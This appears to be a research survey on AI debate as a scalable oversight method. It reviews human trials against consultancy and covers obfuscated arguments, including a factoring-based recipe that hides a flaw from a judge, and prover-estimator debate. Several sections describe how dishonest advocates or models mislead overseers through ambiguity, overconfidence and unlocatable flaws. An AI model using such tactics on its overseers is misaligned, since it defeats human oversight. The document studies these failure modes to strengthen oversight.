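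In a 2025 exchange with Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, Dai applied this to debate. During the debaters' training, a judge may face a type of question they have never considered, and might give a confused answer or need a long time to think. A debater might also find an odd input that makes the judge say yes, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. Dai sees philosophy as people's general method for dealing with unfamiliar questions, but it is slow and may be hard for AI systems to learn.

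Irving broadly agreed that this could happen. He hoped to assume only that people are usually right on the natural distribution, and to find protocols that report uncertainty when the induced distribution moves too far from it. He acknowledged that such a protocol would be too limited to compete with less cautious AI systems if the important questions were all too far from the natural distribution.

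He also suggested relying less on people. Researchers could write down the parts of a subject they understand as code or a formal theory, have people check it on familiar questions, and then use it to answer some unfamiliar ones. Dai replied that philosophers have no quick way to confirm that a formal theory is correct. Several, including Solomonoff induction (a mathematical account of how to learn from evidence) and theories of rational decision, looked good at first but turned out to be flawed.

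Irving thought these examples supported his side. Newtonian physics is false but works across a huge range of problems, and he considered the theories Dai named useful in a similar way. Dai answered that nobody can say precisely where the philosophical theories stop working. An AI system that answered every physics question with Newton's laws would be dangerous, especially if an adversary could choose the questions.

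Irving responded that overseers can notice the limits of their theory without having a better one. Well before they had relativity or quantum mechanics, physicists saw signs that Newton's laws broke down. In a debate, one side could argue that a question falls outside the range in which people have tested a theory, and a judge might be able to assess that claim even if they couldn't understand the correct theory. The system would then decline to answer. This seems plausible in physics, where measured speeds and sizes define the range. The equivalent for a moral principle is less clear, though the order and wording tests could give a rough warning.

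Dai also worries that people accept mistaken philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them, so where they end up depends on where they started. Dai gives the split between analytic and continental philosophy as an example, and suspects that any progress people make is too fragile to withstand much deliberate pressure. The order effects are a small version of this, since the first case people see affects how they judge the next. But those effects last for minutes, so they are weak evidence that people could end up with permanently mistaken values.

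Another participant in the exchange wanted to separate questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions that have no answer until people deliberate and decide what they want. The participant put ethics and decision theory in the second group, and thought that choosing a bad way to deliberate could lose most of the value of the future, but considered this a separate problem from making debate work. Dai thought that decision theory, at least, is more confusing than this distinction suggests.

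Irving's plan leaves some questions unanswered even when the AI systems know the answers. He accepts that this would limit what people could safely use AI for. If AI systems were competing and only those with the better theory could win, this limit would make the plan fail. Irving thinks there is a reasonable chance that the world is not like that, but he is not confident.

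## Choosing between opposing advocates

Researchers test debate on questions with known answers, because nobody can look up whether an untried plan would work. They withhold something the judge would need to work out the answer alone, have advocates argue for opposing answers, and count how often the judge picks the correct one. Judges were right 88% of the time in the most successful human trial, while in two earlier trials the arguments made no difference. To interpret these results, it helps to know what the judge could see, what the judge already believed, and what the researchers compared debate with.

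### A session from the judge's side

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a set-up that later trials adapted. The judge reads a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but hasn't read the story and can't open it. Two debaters have read it, and one of them has to defend the wrong answer. Before the debaters argue, the judge says how likely each answer seems. In 91% of the debates, this estimate was between 45% and 55%.

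Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotes from the story. The quotes appear in yellow, so the judge knows that the words are in the story, though they may not mean what the debater says. A side panel lists the quotes in the order they appear in the story. The judge sees the statements only when both are finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could reveal which debater was dishonest.

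Next, the judge comments or asks questions, updates the two probabilities, and either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round. When the judge ends it, the latest probabilities become the verdict. The judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Stopping immediately at 50% scores −1. Without any extra rounds, giving 90% to the right answer scores −0.15, and giving 90% to the wrong one scores −3.32. Because confident mistakes cost so much, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. A judge who is really 70% sure can expect about −0.88 from saying 70% and −1.10 from saying 90%.

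For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. This consultant has as much space as the two debaters combined and has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so judges can't do better than chance by believing whatever they hear. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has no opponent to point out an answer's faults. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position.

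### The early human trials

The first trials found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) took its questions from QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts that the later story trials also used. Fourteen freelance writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for right and wrong answers, each supported by one to three short passages from the text.

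The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story. Depending on the question, they had the story alone, the story and the selected passages, or the story, passages and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and passages, so adding the arguments didn't help. A quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but they were as accurate as the rest. The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the other side's case.

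The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added rebuttals. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. An advocate for the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that this was typical of bounty hunters. In rebuttal, the opposing advocate pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

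Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could look at the story. They were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% when they saw only the selected passages. This difference could easily be due to chance. Parrish and colleagues then changed the scoring so that judges scored best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more, but the arguments still made no reliable difference. Judges gave wrong answers 13.3% of the time with the arguments and 13.7% without them.

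Michael and colleagues changed several things at once, hiding the story from the judge, letting the judge ask questions, and recruiting better debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers, so the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

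Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. A judge could have beaten the average consultancy score by declaring 50% at the start and stopping.

Michael and colleagues examined about 25 wrong verdicts each from consultancies and debates. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not use important evidence when it was needed, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. They suggest requiring another round in these situations so that the debaters can answer the judge's latest reasoning.

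Judges were overconfident when they felt very sure, as the answers they rated at least 95% likely were right 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues warn that a better liar might have found strategies their debaters missed, and OpenAI's earlier human debates had turned up dishonest tactics that were hard to answer. Michael and colleagues started running consultancies in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so differences in who took part may have affected the comparison, although they checked for this.

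When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 used less than half as much quoted text per round as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one.

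*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a program picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with a 900-word limit. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The researchers had chosen these judges from a group of 30, based on how well they agreed with other judges and explained their decisions.

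Asking the debaters questions did not make judges more accurate, which surprised the researchers. Judges again reached wrong verdicts most often because the honest debater made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotes.

The judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. In the debates without questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. If overall accuracy was 88%, about 77% of the other verdicts were correct. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the others for further checking. These judges tended to be underconfident, whereas the judges in Michael and colleagues' study were overconfident when they reported the highest confidence, so a developer would have to test calibration again for each new group of judges.

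In all these trials, the judge decided by reading the arguments as a whole. The debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 would instead narrow the dispute until the judge had to rule on only one small part, called a leaf question. The results are therefore better evidence of how well people choose between two advocates than of how well they answer leaf questions. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the less structured kind of debate.

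### A text that only the advocates can read

Hiding the story from the judge is a simple way to give the advocates an advantage without an AI system that is smarter than people. Because the stories are fiction, judges also can't rely on what they already know. But the advocates' only expertise is having read something the judge hasn't, and any competent reader could follow the decisive quote once it appeared. A mathematician who disputes a proof in front of a lay judge has a different kind of advantage, since the judge could read every line and still not understand the flaw.

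The judge also relies on software to verify that the debaters' quotes are real. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative version of the story and the judge would have no way to know. Some real disputes allow a similar check, such as running a program against a test, but a dispute about whether a training method will make a future model dishonest has no text to quote from.

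Hiding the story from the judges makes it harder to tell how much the debate itself helped. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, accuracy rose from 60% without help to 88% with debate, but judges without help saw none of the story, while judges of debates saw quotes from it. Some of the 28-point gain probably came from the quotes alone. In Parrish and colleagues' first trial, selected passages helped the judges even though the arguments didn't.

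The comparison with consultancy is fairer in this respect. Consultants in Michael and colleagues' trial revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% for debaters, yet the consultants' judges were less accurate. Debate's advantage therefore didn't come from showing judges more text, but it may have come from showing them quotes chosen by both sides. Neither trial's main comparison included judges who saw both sides' quotes without the arguments, so Parrish and colleagues' finding that arguments add nothing to well-chosen quotes may still hold.

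The trials tested different things, which could explain much of their apparent conflict. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the relevant passages and can search the story, while the later trials tested whether two advocates are better than one for someone who can't.

Evidence from other subjects comes mainly from trials with AI judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered mathematics, coding and logic, where the advocates' advantage over the judge can come from skill as well as from access to a text. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate improved on consultancy by a smaller margin in those subjects.

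### What is wrong with consultancy as a baseline

A consultant who is wrong half of the time is a much worse adviser than most people would keep consulting. Suppose an adviser is right with probability *q*. If the judge accepts right advice with probability *s* and rejects wrong advice with probability *r*, the judge's accuracy is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

Dishonest human consultants in Michael and colleagues' trial fooled their judges 40% of the time, so *r* was 60%. Overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that *s* was about 88%. If the same judges had consulted someone who was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate. Believing everything that person said would have raised it to 90%. The 85% estimate assumes that the judges would have behaved the same way with a more reliable adviser, but they would probably have trusted such an adviser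 more.

A more realistic baseline is *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it chooses. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. Debate therefore hasn't yet been shown to help people more than a good model's ordinary answer would.

Open consultancy is also a flawed baseline, because a judge who accepts every answer from a usually honest model will score well, and researchers couldn't tell from that score if the model later started to deceive people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *When does debate help a weak judge* accepts that open consultancy may be more realistic in some ways but argues that researchers still need to test adversarial advisers. Both comparisons seem necessary, since the even split shows how well judges resist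 a dishonest adviser, while open consultancy shows whether a method is worth using when the adviser is usually honest.

Fabien Roger, the researcher who proposed open consultancy, envisioned developers training the adviser on the judge's approval, so it would learn to pick answers it could persuade the judge to accept. As Recchia and colleagues point out, their own experiments used an adviser without this training, which should be easier to beat.

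Comparing debate to a single consultant also can't show whether debate helps because the judge hears the case for the other answer or because the two sides respond to each other. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) separated these effects with "double consultancy", in which the judge hears from two consultants who argue for opposite answers but never respond to each other. According to Recchia and colleagues, this was the strongest baseline that Arnesen's group tried. If double consultancy did as well as debate in a human trial, the rebuttals would be unnecessary.

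Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that the usual experiments on debate don't generalise to other methods of oversight. They propose measuring how strongly each method rewards an adviser for telling the truth instead of deceiving the judge. This measure is closer to what a developer needs to know before using the judge's verdicts for training.

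### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges who, unlike those in the science-fiction debates, had opinions to defend. The researchers chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Half of the 68 American judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptical of those views.

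The AI model GPT-4o played all the advocates and could cite sources. Judges said whether each claim was true, gave their confidence, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptical judges 62.0%, so a person's general view of the pandemic barely predicted how accurately they judged specific claims. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups, to 71.1% and 69.0%. Consultancy raised it among sceptical judges, from 59.3% to 64.3%, but lowered it among mainstream judges, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

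Rahman and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges. This figure is the gap between the judges' final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Slightly less than half of the gap comes from judges improving during debates, and about half comes from judges getting worse during consultancies. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that the gap differed between the two groups is also weak (p = 0.13).

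Accuracy fell most when a consultant opposed a mainstream judge's first answer, from 65.5% to 52.6%. The table shows the corresponding numbers of sessions for mainstream and sceptical judges, calculated from the published percentages.

| Judges whose consultant opposed them | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, and stayed right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
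| Mainstream | 31 of 40 | 30 of 76 | 65.5% | 52.6% |
| Sceptical | 31 of 43 | 39 of 64 | 59.8% | 65.4% |

Mainstream judges were usually right at first, so a consultant who opposed them was usually wrong (76 of 116 sessions). The judges switched to the consultant's side in 77 sessions, about two-thirds, correcting 31 wrong answers but giving up 46 right ones. This contrasts with Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that disagreement often makes people resist.

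Mainstream judges showed some discernment, following 78% of the consultants who were right and 61% of those who were wrong. If half of the opposing consultants had been right, the same rates would have raised accuracy from 50% to 58.5%, so the fall to 52.6% was partly due to how often the consultants were wrong. Sceptical judges followed right consultants nearly as often (72%) but wrong ones much less often (39%). It's unclear from the experiment why, but perhaps mainstream judges were more impressed by citations to scientific papers.

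Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Their stated confidence was also more accurate after a debate. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy, where lower is better. A judge with no information could score 0.25 by always saying 50%, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

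To measure how much a debate helps, researchers need to record judges' opinions before it starts. These judges were right 63% of the time beforehand and 70% afterward, a gain of 7 points. Comparing their final accuracy with guessing would have put the gain at 20 points. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that accuracy after a debate may reflect what judges already knew rather than any effect of the debate.

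Comparing answers before and after also shows whether a rise of seven points came from judges correcting a few errors and keeping everything else, or from correcting many and introducing nearly as many new ones. A skilled liar can exploit the second kind of judge more easily, even though both kinds have the same final score.

### When the judge knows things the adviser doesn't

A person and a model can do better together than either does alone, even if the person catches no faulty reasoning. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. The pairs scored higher than either the people or the model working alone. Bowman's group suggested that questioning the model closely had helped.

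Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found signs of a simpler explanation. Many people may have answered directly when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none.

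Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. A person knows the answers to 40, including 10 that the model gets wrong, and would get about half of the other 60 right by guessing. Alone, the person scores about 70. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the pair scores 85. But the person misses all 15 of the model's errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves, which are the errors oversight is meant to catch. As models learn more, fewer of their errors will be on things the person happens to know, and the pair's gain over the model alone will shrink toward zero.

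The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if the conversations helped. Bowman's group used a second set of questions, about long stories that people didn't have time to read in full. People couldn't have known those answers in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy for these questions.

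### When the judge knows the adviser is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. In both experiments, the model's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong.

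In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. On their own, participants had been right 55% of the time, while the model was right 75% of the time. After the chat, participants who had not read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who had read them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

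Each participant got one question that the model had answered wrongly and three that it had answered correctly. Across both groups, people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong (38%). Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they gave a wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it had been right (18%). They therefore corrected wrong answers at about twice the rate at which they abandoned right ones. A judge has to do so at more than three times the rate to beat a model that is right 75% of the time, and at more than 19 times the rate to beat one that is right 95% of the time.

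The 72 successes may not all carry over to better models. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it earlier. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions. People would find fewer contradictions if a model lied consistently.

The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and other sources. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, the list included looking up the two words that distinguished the possible translations.

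People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. After roughly 16 hours of research each, both groups did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Experts who examined the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. The list significantly lowered accuracy in the first wave of participants. It made no difference in the second wave, whose members had different instructions and a bonus for each correct answer.

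Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Many took a lack of contrary evidence as support. One participant found nothing that disputed GPT-4's answer and wrote that the only possible conclusion "was that AI was correct".

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Growing more confident in a wrong answer can be reasonable, because if a search would sometimes expose an error, finding nothing is some evidence that there isn't one. But if people weighed such evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average, because some searches would turn up strong contrary evidence. In this study it rose, although there were only 12 wrong answers and online sources may have been unusually unhelpful about them.

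The result is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was better than the person, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone.

In the first experiment, people who read arguments for both answers were right more often than people who didn't on the questions GPT-3.5 had gotten wrong, an encouraging result that the overall accuracy figures don't show. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a further test, but the AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* showed a similar pattern. When the stronger model chose its own answer, adding an opponent gave no consistent overall advantage. It made the judges more accurate when that answer was wrong and less accurate when it was right.

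A judge may still trust the model in a formal debate. Recchia and colleagues point out that the judge may know, or guess, which answer the model would give outside the debate. For example, someone deciding whether a powerful system is safe to use will usually know that the system says it is safe, and may have seen it answer many other questions correctly. Michael, Khan and Rahman, each with colleagues, ran human trials of full debates, but none of them told judges beforehand which answer a usually reliable model preferred.

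## Arguments built so that the flaw cannot be found

In the debates about science-fiction stories, many verdicts were wrong because the honest debater missed a decisive quote that a more skilled debater would have found. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI encountered false arguments that even a skilled debater might not be able to defeat. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could identify the faulty step.

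The team found these arguments by having people debate physics puzzles. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one as deviously as they could. When a dishonest tactic worked, the team looked for a rule that would stop it.

### Physics puzzles before lay judges

The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is what happens to the water level when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces as much water as it turns into. The puzzles need little mathematics, but people easily confuse the concepts involved. The debaters understood the physics and the judges did not, so a judge could read a whole debate and still not see who was right.

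The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. Even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not get reliable results. The team had planned to compare judges' scores statistically, but decided it would learn more by finding and fixing the ways to cheat.

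*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that the team also had trouble finding good judges. Workers from the recruitment site Positly judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to know the answer already.

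### Rules against evasion and misleading framing

In the free-form debates, dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions by pretending not to understand or by replying with a new question, and the judge lost track of which objections they had answered. Closer reading would not have solved this. As Elizabeth Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, a listener who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot know which accusation to look into.

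The debaters do know, so the team changed the rules to let them choose the subject of the next round. Each debater stated several claims and objected to the other's, one disputed claim became the next subject, and whoever won the last round won the debate. But a dishonest debater could stall by returning to the same irrelevant question whenever it was their turn to choose. The team then made debaters give up a small part of their score each time they chose. An honest debater who has spotted a mistake can do this several times and recover all the points when the judge finally sees the mistake, but a dishonest debater who keeps attacking a sound argument never recovers them.

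Other dishonest arguments consisted of true claims that together gave a false impression. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, but none of them was false. To fix this, the team added a question to every round asking which answer was better, given everything both sides had claimed. The honest debater could dispute the reply to that question and explain what was misleading. Ought's experts could not do this because they could only quote.

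Debaters could also gain by sounding too sure. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team switched to a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Under the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues later used for their judges, the honest debater would average −0.14 on such claims and the dishonest one −0.27.

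### Cross-examination and the meaning of "between"

Ambiguous words were harder to expose. In a debate about icebergs, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the trapped air in one claim and only the ice in another. Each claim was defensible with the meaning it used, but no single meaning supported both. The honest debater had about 250 characters to explain this to a judge who already found displacement confusing.

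The trick is easier to see with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A dishonest debater can support a count of five by claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. A judge who sees only one of these exchanges finds nothing wrong with it, because the error is that 5 is counted in both.

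Any fixed meaning of "between" exposes a mistake:

| Which range includes 5 | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lower one | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second count |
| Only the upper one | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first count |
| Both | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | Adding the counts, because 5 appears twice |
| Neither | 2, 3 | 7 | Both counts |

The honest debater therefore needs to make the opponent choose a meaning before the opponent knows which claim is under attack. *Cross-examination* does this by saving a copy of a debater whenever the debater makes a statement. The other side can later question that copy, which has seen nothing since the statement, and show its answers to the judge. In the primes example, the honest debater asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the honest debater disputes the second count and wins,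 because 7 is the only prime left. If it says yes, the honest debater disputes the first count or the addition. If the copy answers at random, it will contradict itself in front of the judge when the honest debater asks several times.

The people playing the debaters could not be copied as easily as an AI system, so the debates used substitutes for copying. In one, if an answer surprised the opponent, the debate went back to the original statement and continued from there with its meaning now fixed. This relied on both players acting in good faith. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question answered for the debater. That gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean.

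With perfect play, the original form of debate could settle any problem in PSPACE. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long, so a judge could in principle rely on an argument too long for anyone to write down. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a mistake if there is one.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

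Real debaters cannot always find the flaw in an argument, even when they think its conclusion is wrong. Barnes, playing both sides of one debate, used the Bernoulli principle to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong and had a separate argument against it, based on perpetual motion, but could not find the faulty step in the Bernoulli argument.

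A dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose. The result is an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in terms of logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and that neither side can settle. The debater then makes two claims:

- A is true.
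- If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose a debater defends a false statement F with two claims, A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which claim to dispute. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way, using another uncertain statement, to produce four claims, exactly one of which is false. After eight rounds there are 256 claims, and each has a 1 in 256 chance of being the false one.

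In a physics debate, the statements also have to sound relevant. The debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, is about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, and resembles something an honest debater would say. After repeating this enough times, the debater has many false claims that the argument takes for granted and can use them to support the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano built such trees for puzzles about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of the trees except by checking every claim.

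In the earlier example of counting primes by repeated halving, Bob could always say which half of Alice's count was wrong. Factoring is a case where he can't. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test can prove that such a number has smaller factors without revealing what they are, but finding them is extremely hard.

Suppose the honest debater says that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors, and presents the primality test along with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater says it has none, picks a number X, and claims that there is no factor below X and no factor above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which, round after round, could factor RSA-2048. If the honest debater guesses instead, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again. The debate eventually reaches a range small enough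 to check, which almost certainly contains no factor, and the judge rules for the dishonest debater.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint, saying that the proof of the quick test contains a mistake they can't locate. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this to work, because the proof is much easier to check than the number is to factor, and the honest debater could probably convince a judge of that. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is then good evidence that it has none. Barnes and Christiano saw no comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart in the physics debates.

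### What the judge would have to notice

Suppose a judge is given an argument of 200 steps, all of which have to be right. One debater says the argument is sound. The other says it contains a mistake but admits to not knowing where. The second debater is telling the truth if the argument is obfuscated, meaning built to hide a flaw, and lying if it is sound, but the judge hears the same thing either way. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find them all correct even if the argument is obfuscated, because almost every step in it is.

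If one of an argument's 200 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it. A judge who initially thought the argument was 50% likely to contain such a flaw should still think it 49% likely after finding nothing in ten checks. The judge would have to check 100 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw. These odds apply only if the judge recognises the faulty step on seeing it, which Ought's judges often failed to do.

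Random checks work much better on an argument whose conclusion would still hold after a few mistakes. If at least 20 of the 200 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, ten checks would find one or more of 20 wrong steps about 66% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument checked this way only if it is fairly short or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They think many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

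Debaters can disagree about a conclusion while hardly disagreeing about any single step. Barnes and Christiano drew one honest argument as a tree, and the largest disagreement over the claims at its leaves was between about 100% and 96% confidence. That gap matters a great deal over a whole argument, because 20 independent steps that are each 96% likely to be right have only a 44% chance of all being right. But the judge had to rule on a single leaf, and often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side.

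The judge needs such high confidence because of how the debaters are scored. Suppose the honest debater gives a step a 99.99% chance of being right and the dishonest one gives it 96%. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater gains very little if the step is right and loses heavily if it is wrong. The judge should favour the honest debater only if the step seems at least 99.3% likely to be right. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect such confidence. The judges in Michael and colleagues' story debates were indeed overconfident when they felt most sure.

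Obfuscated arguments can be hard to tell apart from honest ones. They are long and depend on every step, but so were some of the honest arguments. Two honest argument trees had more than 20 claims each, even though the researchers had drawn only part of them. Obfuscated arguments also differ from the reasoning that led the debater to an answer, but the same may be true of an honest expert's argument. Experts often rely on concepts and instincts they developed by solving many problems. To convince a lay judge, they have to replace these with a much longer chain of small steps, and they may be unable to find a mistake in that chain themselves.

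One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument was suspicious. Barnes considered this the obvious next step, but worried that the expert's reasons would be hard to defend. A physicist might feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another won't, but have no argument for this beyond experience.

### How strong this evidence is

Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work. A small group of skilled players tried tactics on a few puzzles, sometimes with one person playing both sides, and the researchers judged what worked. They published no estimate of how often obfuscated arguments fool judges or how often an honest expert fails to find the flaw. Barnes said that they had mostly looked over the arguments themselves and that other people need not be convinced. A reader who asked whether they had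 shown the transcripts to other experts was told that they had not done so systematically.

Barnes wrote in 2025 that the honest players might have done better with arguments that relied more on independent lines of evidence. But people may not be naturally good at building obfuscated arguments, and an AI system that trained to build them could be better at it.

The examples show that an honest debater can know a conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw, since the factoring case depends only on factoring being hard. No one knows how often this would happen in debates on ordinary subjects. Controlled debate trials since then have provided little evidence about it, and Irving thinks they have been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem.

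### Prover-estimator debate

The honest debater loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require them to point to the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose rules that instead require only an estimate of how likely each claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, makes these estimates.

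1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how likely the answer is to be true.
2. Alice divides the current claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit his earlier one for the claim they support. Alice has bet on whether the earlier one was too high or too low, and she gains or loses according to the size and direction of any mismatch. She can also decline to bet.
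5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the process repeats with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities, and Alice gains or loses by how far his last estimate was from the human verdict.

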